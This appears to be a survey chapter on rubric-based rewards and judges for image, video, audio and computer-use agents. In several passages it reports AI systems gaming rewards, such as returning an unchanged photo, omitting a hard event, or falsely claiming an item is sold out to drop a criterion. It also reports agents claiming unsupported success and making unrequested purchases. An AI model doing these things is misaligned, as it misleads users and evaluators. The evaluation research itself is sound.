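Suppose a user asks for a picture of an imaginary lighthouse and a short description of it. The model draws a lighthouse with red stripes and describes one with blue stripes. Either would be good by itself, so a judge that evaluates them separately will approve both.

Patel and colleagues left out such comparisons because judging several media together can be harder than answering the prompt. Their guidelines offer a partial remedy, which is to state a required fact in the criteria for both media. If a diagram and its explanation should both show an oceanic plate sliding under a continental one, each has its own criterion for this, so if they contradict each other, one of them will fail. This doesn't work for the lighthouse, because the prompt lets the model choose the colour.

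The guidelines also rule out criteria that require the judge to compare the output with the user's own picture. This is a problem for photo editing. Patel and colleagues examined a small sample of outputs that the judge had accepted but the annotators had rejected, and most were edits that were unfaithful to the original image or video. The judge had received the original, but the criteria were written so that they could be checked without it.

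UEval allows criteria that check whether text and images match. For a guide to drawing an emoji, one criterion requires each picture to show the action described in the step with the same number. Mismatches are common enough to justify such criteria. For example, when GPT-5-Thinking explained how to draw a cartoon cat, it labelled two different pictures as step 5.

### RubricRL: ten criteria as a reward

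Before rubrics, developers mostly trained image models with scores that another model assigns to the whole picture. CLIPScore, for example, measures how closely a picture matches its description, and HPSv2 predicts how much people will like it. Some developers combine several of these scores with fixed weights. A single overall score doesn't show what is wrong with the picture.

RubricRL, the method of Feng and colleagues, replaces these scores with a rubric for each prompt:

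1. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model that accepts images, reads the prompt and proposes up to ten criteria. The team repeats this several times with the categories in a different order and pools the results.
2. The same model selects the ten most important criteria. Six or seven concern the content of the prompt, and three or four concern visual quality.
3. The image model produces 16 candidates, and o4-mini judges each candidate on one criterion at a time, which takes 160 verdicts per prompt.
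4. The reward is the share of the ten criteria that the picture meets.
5. Training uses only four of the 16 candidates: some with the highest rewards and a random choice from the rest.

The paper's abstract describes a weighting that adapts to the prompt, but the formula is a plain average. The prompt therefore affects which criteria are on the list but not how much each one counts.

Two of the models in the experiments, based on the language models Phi3 and Qwen2.5, build a picture from a sequence of codes, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. GRPO works for them without much change. The other two, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole picture over many steps. For these, the team used a method called DiffusionNFT, which converts a picture's advantage A into a number between 0 and 1:

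ρ = ½ + ½ · clip(A/5, −1, 1)

"Clip" limits values to the range −1 to 1. An average picture gets a ρ of 0.5, and one with an advantage of 1.39 gets 0.64. Training then moves the model towards the picture with weight ρ and away from it with weight 1 − ρ.

The main test is GenEval, which has 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. The next table compares RubricRL with the best of six other rewards, all of which the team ran with the same training set-up.

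| Image model | Before training | Best other reward | RubricRL | Counting, before and after RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 0.46 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.524 | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.909 | 0.71 → 0.86 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.897 | 0.75 → 0.84 |

Choosing four candidates from 16 adds little to the score. When the Phi3 model produced only four candidates and used them all, the score was still 0.835. The number of criteria matters more. The score was 0.787 with four criteria, 0.833 with eight and 0.843 with twelve. Yes/no verdicts worked better than graded ones, which gave a score of 0.817.

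The comparison favours RubricRL because the instructions for selecting its ten criteria name GenEval and a second benchmark, DPG-Bench, as the goals and reserve places on the list for each. The other rewards had no such guidance, so part of RubricRL's lead may come from training on what the tests measure. Its lead with Phi3 was smaller on DPG-Bench, where it scored 86.1 and HPSv2 scored 84.9.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real. GenEval checks pictures with object detectors and classifiers, so a model can't do well on it just by producing pictures that o4-mini rates highly. When Feng and colleagues showed people pictures for 100 prompts from models trained with different rewards, people chose the RubricRL pictures most often.

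### Lens and WeLM-Image

Two image models from 2026 use rubric rewards as one step in a longer training process. *Lens* (Microsoft's Lens team, 2026) presents a fairly small model with 3.8 billion parameters. After its main training, the model followed prompts closely, but its pictures sometimes had visual faults. The team, which includes several of RubricRL's authors, adapted the RubricRL method.

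GPT-4.1 writes ten criteria for each of 8,406 prompts. The team adds the same eleventh criterion to every list, which requires the whole image to be "structurally coherent and physically plausible". This covers faults that no prompt would mention, such as a baker with three hands. The image model generates 24 pictures per prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini judges them.

Lens scored 0.930 on GenEval, ahead of several much larger models. The main results don't include the model's score just before this step, so they don't show how much the rubric contributed. The choice of prompts did matter. With a quarter of the prompts, the GenEval score was 0.916. Without the prompts that call for written text, accuracy on a test of text in images was 0.832, compared with 0.869 for the full set.

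*WeLM-Image* (WeChat Vision, 2026) describes a model that Tencent built for its messaging app. The rubric measures only how well the picture matches the prompt, and three other rewards cover aesthetics, rendered text and visual naturalness. This division makes sense for two reasons, which may not be the team's own. Users rarely specify that a picture should be beautiful or look natural, so criteria drawn from the prompt would mostly omit these qualities. Also, as a model improves, more of its candidates will meet every criterion. GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical scores, but a graded aesthetics score can still separate the candidates.

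Text in an image is a different case, because a prompt often specifies the exact words. WeLM-Image has to produce posters with long passages in Chinese and English, and a yes/no criterion is too coarse for them. A poster with one wrong character out of 200 and a poster full of meaningless shapes both fail the criterion "the text is correct". A separate text reward can give partial credit.

A drawback is that somebody has to balance four rewards, the problem RubricRL was meant to avoid. WeChat Vision has had mixed results with specialized scores. When the team selected training examples that combine several pictures, it tried setting minimum scores for measures such as facial similarity, text recognition and aesthetics, but these minimums rejected many good examples. A multimodal model used as a judge rejected few good examples and found nearly all of the faults the team had inserted.

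WeChat Vision uses a checklist for each photo-editing instruction, covering the requested change, the preservation of everything else, and visual quality. An edit earns a reward only if it follows the instruction. Without this condition, a model could return the photograph unchanged and get full credit for preservation and quality.

### Can the judge count?

RubricRL did not improve the Qwen2.5 model's counting. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which miscounts when objects overlap or merge, such as zebras standing close together or tangled bicycles. Weak image models produce many such pictures. The team's results from training the Phi3 model with weaker judges support this explanation.

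| Judge | GenEval | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 0.762 | 0.456 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 0.791 | 0.456 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 0.796 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.569 |
| o4-mini | 0.847 | 0.613 |

The smallest judge improved other skills but did not improve counting. With either of the two smaller judges, the rubric did worse than CLIPScore, which reached 0.809. RubricRL's advantage over simpler rewards therefore depends on a strong judge.

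But miscounting can't fully explain the result for Qwen2.5. In another test, the untrained model produced eight pictures for each GenEval prompt, and o4-mini chose the best four. This raised the counting score from 0.25 to 0.375, so the judge could recognize better counts even among a weak model's pictures. The difference may come from the prompts, since GenEval's counting prompts specify little besides the count, while in a long training prompt the count may be one criterion out of ten.

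Across all kinds of criteria, o4-mini's verdicts matched human annotators' 94.8% of the time. Each reward combines ten verdicts, so if the errors are independent, about 41% of images receive at least one wrong verdict. One wrong verdict shifts the reward by 0.1, which can change the ranking of images with similar scores.

### Can yes/no criteria capture taste?

People who agree on how many loaves a picture shows may still disagree about whether it is beautiful. Patel and colleagues tell their criterion writers to replace such impressions with properties that anyone can observe. Instead of "the image is visually appealing", a criterion for a diagram should require readable labels and an uncluttered layout. This makes the verdict more reliable but changes what is being judged, because a readable diagram can still be ugly.

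An aesthetic criterion builds one person's taste into the rubric. The one in RubricRL's cat-and-dog example requires sharp focus, realistic lighting and natural textures. A grainy photograph with a soft blur could fail it, even if the photographer chose both on purpose. A model trained with this criterion would learn to avoid that look even where it suits the picture.

When a criterion leaves room for interpretation, the score depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues had six models grade the same GPT-5-Thinking answers. The scores ranged from 80.0 to 85.5 on questions about landmarks, which have definite answers, and from 45.4 to 74.3 on illustrated guides to technical tasks. Some of the wider spread may come from errors of perception, because the guides contain more pictures. But the guides also have looser criteria, such as whether a series of pictures shows a logical progression.

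In RubricRL, Feng and colleagues found that yes/no verdicts work better than graded ones on GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects in the right places. But they suggest that graded verdicts may work better for subtle visual qualities, because they reward small improvements that wouldn't change a yes/no verdict.

### One model in several roles

In RubricRL, o4-mini writes the criteria, selects ten of them and judges the images. It also wrote the training prompts by describing existing images. If it tends to overlook a detail, such as which hand a person uses, it may leave that detail out of both the prompt and the criteria, and no later step will correct the omission.

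Feng and colleagues had ten annotators check 1,000 criteria for 100 prompts. The annotators found that 98.1% of the criteria were consistent with the prompt, and 0.95% contained a requirement that the model had made up. These results suggest that the listed criteria are mostly sound, but the annotators didn't check whether any were missing. In the bakery example, all six criteria would pass this check, but the image model could still learn to draw square loaves.

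Lens splits the drafting and applying of criteria between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but the two models are closely related and may share weaknesses. UEval uses one model for both steps, but human reviewers read every criterion before it was applied and added missing ones. That is feasible for a fixed set of 1,000 questions. RubricRL's training set has 11,000 images, each with several possible prompts, so a full review would take far longer, though people could check a sample for omissions.

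## What changes when the output is video or sound?

A criterion for a still image, such as "shows exactly three loaves", applies to the whole picture. A video changes over time, so its criteria must also specify when they apply. "The lamp is lit" can be false in the first second of a clip and true in the third without either being an error. Sometimes the moment a criterion refers to never occurs. If nobody switches the lamp on, a judge can't decide whether its light falls correctly on the desk.

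### PhyRubric's desk lamp

*PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether videos from ten text-to-video models follow everyday physics. Each of the 245 prompts describes one short event and its outcome. In one, someone turns the key switch on the base of a desk lamp, and the lamp lights. Because the prompt states the outcome, the team could settle the criteria before generating any video. A language model drafted the criteria, and three people reviewed them. The lamp rubric has twelve criteria.

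| Criterion | Concerns | Level |
|---|---|---|
| There is a desk lamp with a key switch on its base | caption | primary |
| Someone turns the key | caption | primary |
| The lamp lights | caption | primary |
| The lamp is dark before the turn | caption | secondary |
| The order is dark, turn, lit | caption | secondary |
| There is one lamp, it keeps its shape, and the hand passes through nothing | physics | fatal |
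| Nothing in view appears, vanishes or merges without a cause, and nothing passes through anything else | physics | fatal |
| The lamp lights when the key clicks over, and only then | physics | core |
| The lamp then stays lit | physics | core |
| The light reaches the shade and the desk | physics | major |
| The lamp and the objects around it stay put | physics | major |
| Colours and shapes stay the same apart from the light | physics | minor |

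Each physics criterion lists visible signs of failure, and the judge may fail the criterion only if one of them appears in the video. For example, the criterion for when the lamp lights fails if the lamp stays dark after the key turns, is already lit before then, or comes on while nobody is touching the key.

A caption criterion is either met or unmet. A physics criterion can also be judged "not shown", when the moment or region it concerns never appears. If the central event never happens, the video gets no physics score. Suppose the caption says someone turns the lamp's key, but nobody touches the lamp and it stays dark for the whole clip. The video already loses points on the caption, so failing the physics criterion too would penalize the same fault twice. Passing it would give a motionless video full marks for physics.

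Both scores run from 1 to 5. The caption score is 5 if the video meets every caption criterion, 4 if it misses only secondary ones, 3 if it misses one primary criterion and 2 if it misses more. An unrelated video gets 1. The physics score is 5 if nothing fails, and otherwise:

physics score = max(1, c − max(0, h − 1))

Here c is a ceiling set by the worst failure (1 for fatal, 2 for core, 3 for major, 4 for minor), and h is the number of failures that are major or worse. Four invented clips of the lamp show how this works.

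| Clip | Caption score | Failed physics criteria | Physics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp lights, but the desk stays dark | 5 | one major | 3 |
| The lamp lights, the desk stays dark, and the lamp goes out by itself | 5 | one core, one major | 1 |
| Someone turns the key, but the lamp stays dark | 3 | one core | 2 |
| Nobody touches the dark lamp | 2 | none, because the event is not shown | none |

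If someone in the clip turns the key and the lamp stays dark, the clip still loses points on both scales. "Not shown" applies only when the situation is missing, and here only the effect is missing.

The ceiling also differs from the weighted share of criteria used for written answers. If a hand passed through the lamp but everything else was right, the clip would fail both fatal criteria and meet the other five physics criteria. Its weighted share would be 0.71 with equal weights, but under the ceiling it would score 1, the lowest possible score.

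### Videos that avoid the event

A quarter of the 2,433 videos never showed the event described in the caption. The share was 5.7% for Seedance 2.5, the best generator in the test, and 44.5% for LTX-Video-2B, a small open model. Earlier tests gave every video a physics score, including those without the event. Scored that way, LTX-Video-2B would have ranked above two models with about seven times as many parameters, largely because it so often left out the event it could have gotten wrong.

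Seedance 2.5 scored at least 4 on both scales in 44.2% of its videos, compared with 14.9% for the best open model. When a video showed the event fully, the physics was plausible 74.1% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair faulty videos without training. They had a language model rewrite 100 captions that one generator had handled badly, using a diagnosis of each failed video. The average caption score rose from 2.55 to 3.19, but the physics score stayed at 3.37. The more detailed rewritten prompts made the generator show the event more often but didn't make its physics more plausible.

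### Agreement with human verdicts

An AI agent gave the first verdicts, and the three reviewers then checked each one against the video. Two reviewers independently checked 150 videos and agreed on 95.3% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.87. But both started from the agent's verdicts and had worked on the rubrics, so two new reviewers working without the agent's verdicts would probably agree less often.

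The reviewers changed 2.8% of the agent's caption verdicts and 5.6% of its physics verdicts. Most of the physics corrections were for violations the agent had missed, which were typically small or brief. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, could zoom in on any part of a clip at the full frame rate. That takes many steps per video, so the team also trained a judge that needs less compute, using 3,600 videos the agent had labelled. This judge gets 16 evenly spaced frames and normally no rubric. The next table gives the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

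| Judge | Gets the rubric | Caption | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | no | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | yes | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | no | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to give two scores | yes | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to give a verdict on each criterion | yes | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | no | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The untrained model's physics scores were close to random, and the rubric made them slightly worse. Precise criteria are of little use to a judge that can't detect what they describe. Even after training, the model did better when it read the rubric and gave two overall scores than when it judged each criterion separately. This is evidence that splitting a judgement into small questions doesn't always make it more accurate.

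Some of the errors cancel out over many videos. When the trained judge scores each generator by how often its videos pass on both scales, the scores correlate with human ones at 0.93. That is good enough for a leaderboard, but less reassuring for GRPO, which compares individual outputs for the same prompt.

### What happens between the frames

A judge that sees only a few frames of a video can miss a fault, however well it interprets each frame. In one of the PhyRubric videos, a spoon stirring mustard and ketchup jumps to a new place between 1.50 and 1.62 seconds. Sixteen frames from a five-second clip are about a third of a second apart, so a judge would see the spoon in one place and then in another, just as if it had moved normally.

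*RAVEN-Eval* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 video generators on 250 tasks. Its judges receive only eight frames per video, which is about one every 0.7 seconds for a clip of five to six seconds. Each task has its own criteria for the details in its prompt, and all tasks share lower-priority criteria for qualities such as visual fidelity and naturalness. In about a fifth of the tasks, the prompt gives only clues to what should happen, and the rubric states the outcome that the generator has to infer.

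Three language models compare the videos in pairs using the rubric, and each judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a judge's preference changes with the order, the comparison counts for less. Jia and colleagues chose comparisons over separate scores because strong generators often get the same absolute score. Comparing videos helps with fine differences in what the frames show, but it can't recover an event that happened between frames.

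### AesRM: fifteen aesthetic criteria

A video reward needs to distinguish between several attempts at one prompt, and the attempts may differ mainly in how they look. Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, divide the look of a video into 15 criteria in three groups:

- six on colour and light, such as colour quality and the light source
- four on fidelity, such as sharpness and whether objects keep their shape
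- five on camera work, such as composition and focal length

Experts compared pairs of videos and recorded which was better on each group of these criteria, with a short reason. About 19,000 pairs went into training a reward model and about 2,500 into a benchmark. Because the experts' labels apply to whole groups of criteria, they can't directly show whether a verdict on a single criterion, such as focal length, is right.

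To get reasoning for every criterion, Han and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the experts' conclusions and asked it to explain them. Gemini sometimes invented faults to fit a conclusion, and in one case it described severe colour errors in a normal video. The researchers therefore sampled several explanations per pair and kept reasoning that was consistent across the samples and whose combined verdicts matched the experts' choice. This removes some inventions but would not remove a mistake that Gemini makes every time.

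The judge also had to learn basic visual concepts. Before training, InternVL 3.5, an open model that accepts images, identified the type of shot composition correctly only about 20% of the time.

The finished reward model, AesRM, has two versions. One outputs its verdicts with an explanation for each criterion, and the other, meant as a quick training signal, outputs only which of two videos is better in each group. Han and colleagues used AesRM to train the open video generator Wan2.2 and report better colour, more sophisticated lighting and richer detail than with earlier aesthetic rewards.

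### RewardVerse: keeping scores apart

In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that judges give most videos nearly the same high score. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to score videos from 1 to 5, the average was 4.75, and the two videos tied in 182 of 240 pairs, which left GRPO nothing to learn from in those pairs.

One way to reduce ties is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If the judge gives a 4 a probability of 60% and a 5 a probability of 40%, the score is 4.4. This removed all but one of the ties. Adding a rubric then nearly doubled the spread of the scores, but the share of pairs in the right order fell from 79.5% to 75.4%. For the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rubric raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.59. Together with the PhyRubric results, this suggests that a rubric only helps a judge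 that is already skilled enough.

Tang and colleagues therefore train one model both to write the criteria and to apply them. It writes them from the prompt and the quality in question, such as lighting, without seeing the video. Each criterion has a weight and gets a score from 1 to 5. Training reinforces rubrics that give a higher score to the video people preferred. A second training signal calibrates the size of the difference:

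loss = |(score of preferred video − score of other video) − human difference| / 4

Suppose people rate two videos 4.5 and 3.0, and the model rates them 4.6 and 4.4. The gap is 1.5 in the human ratings and 0.2 in the model's, so the loss is 1.3/4, or 0.325. The model ranks the videos correctly but still has to learn how large the gap is.

Trained on only 480 pairs, RewardVerse produced scores that had an average correlation of 0.53 with human ratings across 16 qualities. A model trained on the same pairs without a rubric reached 0.44. On the ten qualities that all the competing reward models cover, RewardVerse led by 0.554 to 0.467. Its lead shrank to 0.446 against 0.427 in rank correlation, which measures only whether the videos are in the right order.

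Training a larger version of the video generator Wan2.2 with this reward had a small effect. Its imaging quality rose from 0.640 to 0.653, and its text score on VBench, a video benchmark, rose from 0.428 to 0.446. Training with an older reward model, VideoReward, raised imaging quality to 0.648 but lowered the text score to 0.392.

### VideoGen-Agent: measuring motion with code

Some physical criteria don't need a judge's eyes. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *VideoGen-Agent*, train an agent that uses search engines, a physics simulator and existing video generators to produce a video. In one task, a rubber ball weighing 0.3 kg hits the edge of a 3 kg metal cube at 8 metres per second. The reward has three parts:

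r = 0.5 · video + 0.4 · tool use + 0.1 · format

Gemini 3.1 Pro assigns most of the video score, using a different rubric for each of six kinds of task. For physics tasks, which cover only collisions and falling objects, a program also checks the motion and gives 1 if the relative error is within 10% and 0 otherwise. This check has a weight of 0.20 within the video score, so it can change the total reward by 0.10 if the weights in the video score add up to 1.

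The agent scored 75.6 out of 100 on the team's own benchmark, compared with 56.5 for its basic video generator alone. On physics, the score rose from 46.2 to 67.9. Training changed only the agent, so these gains don't mean the generator learned any physics. Removing the video part of the reward lowered the overall score to 73.3, and removing the tool part lowered it to 71.2. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the motion check.

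The benchmark uses the same judge, Gemini, and the same rubrics as the reward, so an agent could score well by exploiting biases in Gemini's scoring rather than by making better videos. In a partly independent check, human raters preferred the agent's videos to those of the basic generator in 88% of comparisons. In a separate test on 600 pairs, Gemini chose the same video as most of the raters 92% of the time. Agreement was 94% for physics but only 72% for specialized procedures, such as a named tai chi movement.

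Li and colleagues set an easier task than PhyRubric did, which helps explain the 94% despite PhyRubric's weak physics correlations. Only the order of two videos had to match the raters' choice, and the physics was limited to collisions and falls. In PhyRubric, the judges' scores for single videos had to follow the human scores, and the videos also covered heat, light, electricity and sound.

### Criteria for sound

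PhyRubric's videos are silent, so the criteria in its sound category cover only the visible effects of sound, such as a sheet of paper flapping over a loudspeaker. In 44.4% of the videos showing an event that should have such an effect, the effect was missing or came at the wrong time or place. RAVEN-Eval's videos are also silent.

When the output is a recording, the criteria again have to specify the moment to check. Suppose someone asks an audio model to remove a dog's bark from an interview. The bark at the twelfth second has to be gone, the speaker's words have to be unchanged, and the background noise has to continue without a gap. A judge who has only a transcript can check the words but not the bark or the noise. Nor can the judge check whether a spoken reply sounds calm, because an irritated voice can say the same words.

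A written description of the recording could add what the transcript leaves out. Any mistake by the person or model writing it would then affect the verdict, as with a misread chart. A judge that accepts audio avoids this step but has to detect the difference in the sound itself. Patel and colleagues included such a judge in their test of generated media, but its overall rate of agreement with human annotators doesn't separate its judgments of sound from its judgments of visuals.

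## How do criteria for an agent's actions differ from criteria for an answer?

When an agent clicks through a shop's website or sends an email, its judge can examine both the trajectory (the full record of the run, including messages, actions, tool results and screenshots) and the environment state (the condition of the files, accounts and applications that the agent can change). Criteria for an answer describe what the text should contain, but criteria for an agent's actions also have to cover what the agent should leave alone and how to grade a failure it could not have prevented.

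Suppose one user asks a chatbot where to buy organic blueberries, and another asks an agent to buy them from a particular shop, or ordinary ones if the organic ones are sold out.

| Subject | Criterion for the answer | Criterion for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Names a shop that sells organic blueberries | Orders blueberries from the shop the user named |
| Accuracy | Gives the current price | Reports the same price as the checkout page |
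| Substitute | Mentions ordinary blueberries as an alternative | Orders ordinary blueberries only if the organic ones are sold out |
| Obstacle | Mentions that the shop requires an account | Reports a login page it cannot get past, and does not claim to have ordered |
| Extras | Recommends no unrelated products | Adds nothing else to the order |
| Permission | Suggests checking the total before paying | Stops before payment unless the user has allowed it to pay |

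A judge can check most of the criteria in the middle column by reading the answer. The criteria in the right-hand column depend on what happened on the website, and several apply only in certain circumstances. When the rubric is written, nobody knows whether those circumstances will arise.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe how they dealt with such problems. A verifier is the whole system that gathers evidence about an agent's work and judges it against the criteria. Their Universal Verifier, built mainly at Microsoft Research, grades agents that use websites, and a language model writes a new rubric for every task. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in agreement with human graders during development.

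### Process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives each run two scores. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. The process score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent acted, given what was within its control:

r_process = Σ eᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the maximum number of points for criterion i, and eᵢ is the number the agent earned. Both sums include only criteria that have no condition or whose condition was true. An agent can earn part of the points for a criterion, unlike in a yes/no rubric.

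The verifier judges the outcome by the user's main intention. If someone asks for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, the verifier accepts the booking on the assumption that the user mostly wants the table. It also accepts small differences such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an unrequested warranty added to a purchase or a made-up fact in the agent's report.

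Process and outcome scores often differ. Rosset and colleagues applied the verifier to GPT-5's runs on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, and counted a process score of at least 0.8 as a success. 63.5% of the runs succeeded on process, but only 39.9% on outcome. On an older set, WebVoyager, the figures were 79.4% and 71.0%. Obstacles on the websites explain only part of these gaps, because a run can lose up to a fifth of its process points and still count as a success.

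### Which failures are the agent's fault?

The process score excuses failures that the agent could not control, such as those caused by a CAPTCHA, a login page for which the agent has no password, a closed business, a fully booked restaurant, or a search that finds nothing matching the user's requirements. It penalizes avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, reasoning incorrectly, claiming success without evidence, or giving up after one failed attempt.

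An agent that meets an obstacle must report it clearly to get full credit. It doesn't have to look for a way around the obstacle, but if it finds one and delivers a correct result, the outcome counts as a success.

These rules leave some cases open. If a page fails to load and the agent reports this and stops, the judge could attribute the failure to an obstacle outside the agent's control or to a lack of effort. A login page is outside the agent's control if the user gave it no password, but failing to use a password the user provided is an avoidable mistake.

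### Conditional criteria

The blueberry task needs one criterion for buying organic fruit and another for buying ordinary fruit, but no correct run can meet both. The Universal Verifier therefore marks each as conditional when it writes the rubric. After the run, it checks the screenshots to see which condition was true and removes the other criterion from both sums in the formula.

In an example from Rosset and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or to say if there are no flights. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, for a total of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the seat-price criterion would not have counted, and an agent that did the rest equally well would have scored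 9/9.

The judge has to check the condition against evidence about the website. If the judge accepted the agent's statement that organic blueberries were sold out, an agent could remove a criterion by making a false claim.

Conditional criteria also make runs harder to compare. RubricRL scores every picture generated for a prompt on the same ten criteria, but two attempts at the blueberry task can be scored out of different totals if the shop runs out of organic blueberries between them.

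The wording of the criteria still comes from the task alone. In early versions of the verifier, a language model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single call, and it tended to write criteria that suited whatever the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues therefore separated the two steps.

### Side effects

A side effect is a change the agent makes that the user did not ask for. One user asked an agent to compare the shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. The rubric had no criterion against this, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong.

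After scoring the rubric, the Universal Verifier checks the trajectory again for unrequested changes that the criteria have not already penalized. Such a side effect lowers the process score according to its severity and almost always makes the outcome a failure.

Two invented runs of the blueberry task show how the rules work together. Organic blueberries are sold out in both, and the user has explicitly allowed the agent to pay. In run 1, the shop requires a login at checkout. The agent has no password, so it stops and reports the problem. In run 2, the payment goes through, but the order also includes a jar of honey.

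| Criterion | Maximum | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds out whether organic blueberries are in stock | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| If they are, puts them in the basket | 3 | does not apply | does not apply |
| If they are not, puts ordinary blueberries in the basket | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pays, or reports an obstacle outside its control | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Buys nothing else (added after the run) | 2 | not added | 0 |
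| **Process score** | | **10/10 = 1.0** | **10/12 = 0.83** |
| **Outcome score** | | **0** | **0** |

If the criterion for organic blueberries had stayed in the rubric, run 1 would have scored 10/13, or 0.77, which is below the 0.8 mark. The agent would have failed on process because the shop was out of stock.

The verifier sets the penalty for a side effect according to how serious it judges the effect to be. The honey costs little, so it adds only two points to the denominator. If the agent had signed the user up for a yearly membership and the verifier had set the penalty at five points, run 2 would have scored 10/15, or 0.67.

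Neither score measures how useful the result is. A user who needs blueberries for tonight would probably prefer run 2, even with the honey, but run 2 has the lower process score and the same outcome score.

Side effects were rare in the runs that Rosset and colleagues analysed. The verifier found between 0.2 and 2 per 100 runs, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. It found many more hallucinations (claims that the screenshots contradicted or did not support), between 40 and 108 per 100 runs.

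### Invented requirements and repeated penalties

A language model that writes a rubric may add requirements the user never stated. Rosset and colleagues call these phantom criteria. In one task, the user wanted the agent to find a concert in Nashville on the ticket site Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the three invented criteria, and with the rest almost unchanged, it earned 5 of 6 points and passed.

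Another problem is that one mistake can lower the score on several criteria, as when image C in the bakery example lost two points for one missing sign. This happens easily with agents because later steps depend on earlier ones. In one task, the agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, and so looked up the wrong person's net worth.

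The Universal Verifier grades each step by whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at that point. The agent therefore lost points for choosing the wrong name but not for looking up that person's net worth. If listing the members, choosing the name and finding the net worth had equal weight, the process score would be 0.67, compared with 0.33 if the lookup also lost points. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong answer.

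### Tools and permission

For agents that work mainly by calling tools, such as a calendar, a database or a payment service, criteria can specify which tool the agent should call and with what information. Rosset and colleagues' list of errors includes calling a tool with wrong arguments, calling one that doesn't exist, and making a call that differs from what the agent has just said it would do. These errors occurred between 2 and 5 times per 100 runs, although the agents in those runs mostly operated websites.

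The order of calls matters most when the agent can't undo one of them. An assistant that has to move a flight booking should check that the new flight has a free seat before cancelling the old booking. If it cancels first and happens to find a seat, the final booking is the same as if it had checked first, so only a criterion about the order of the calls can detect the mistake.

The grade also depends on what the user has permitted, so two agents can leave the same unpaid basket and receive opposite grades. Rosset and colleagues use the term "critical point" for the boundary of a transaction, such as the moment before payment. Stopping there is correct if the user has not allowed the agent to go further, but it is a failure on both scores if the user has.

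Rubrics do not always treat an instruction to buy something as permission to pay. When one user asked an agent to find the best men's face wash according to two magazines and buy it on Amazon, the rubric required the agent to reach the critical point and stop there, before paying. A user who expected the face wash to arrive might disagree that the agent had succeeded.

A task may lack information the agent needs, such as a travel date. An agent that asks for it succeeds, while one that guesses fails if the guess causes an error or the result doesn't match what the user wanted.

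### Evidence and unstated expectations in research reports

A research agent searches the web, often for many minutes, and writes a long report with citations. Its actions change little outside the report, so most benchmarks grade only the text. The criteria still differ from those for a chatbot's answer, because readers expect the report to support its claims with evidence and cover points they may not have known to ask about.

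Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, collected 101 research questions and wrote 2,593 criteria for them. The work took more than 2,800 hours, and people wrote all of the criteria without help from a language model. These people had a scientific or technical background and worked on subjects they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in each question. The criteria fall into six types:

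- explicit requirements, which the question states
- implicit requirements, which an informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment
- synthesis, meaning that the report draws conclusions across sources instead of listing facts
- references, meaning that citations are specific and support the claims
- communication, such as clear structure and a suitable tone
- instruction following, such as leaving out a topic the user excluded

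Explicit and implicit requirements are the two largest types. Grading implicit requirements need not conflict with the Universal Verifier's rule against grading things the user never asked for, because unrequested additions do less harm in a report than in an agent's actions. A reader loses little if a report on a treatment also mentions its side effects, whereas an agent that buys something unrequested spends the user's money. The sources of the criteria also differ, since three people worked on each rubric in *ResearchRubrics*, while a language model wrote the phantom criteria.

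Weights run from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory, meaning they determine whether the report is adequate, while those with smaller weights cover optional qualities. This distinction helps interpret a score such as 60%, which could describe a report with a dangerous gap or a sound report that lacks polish.

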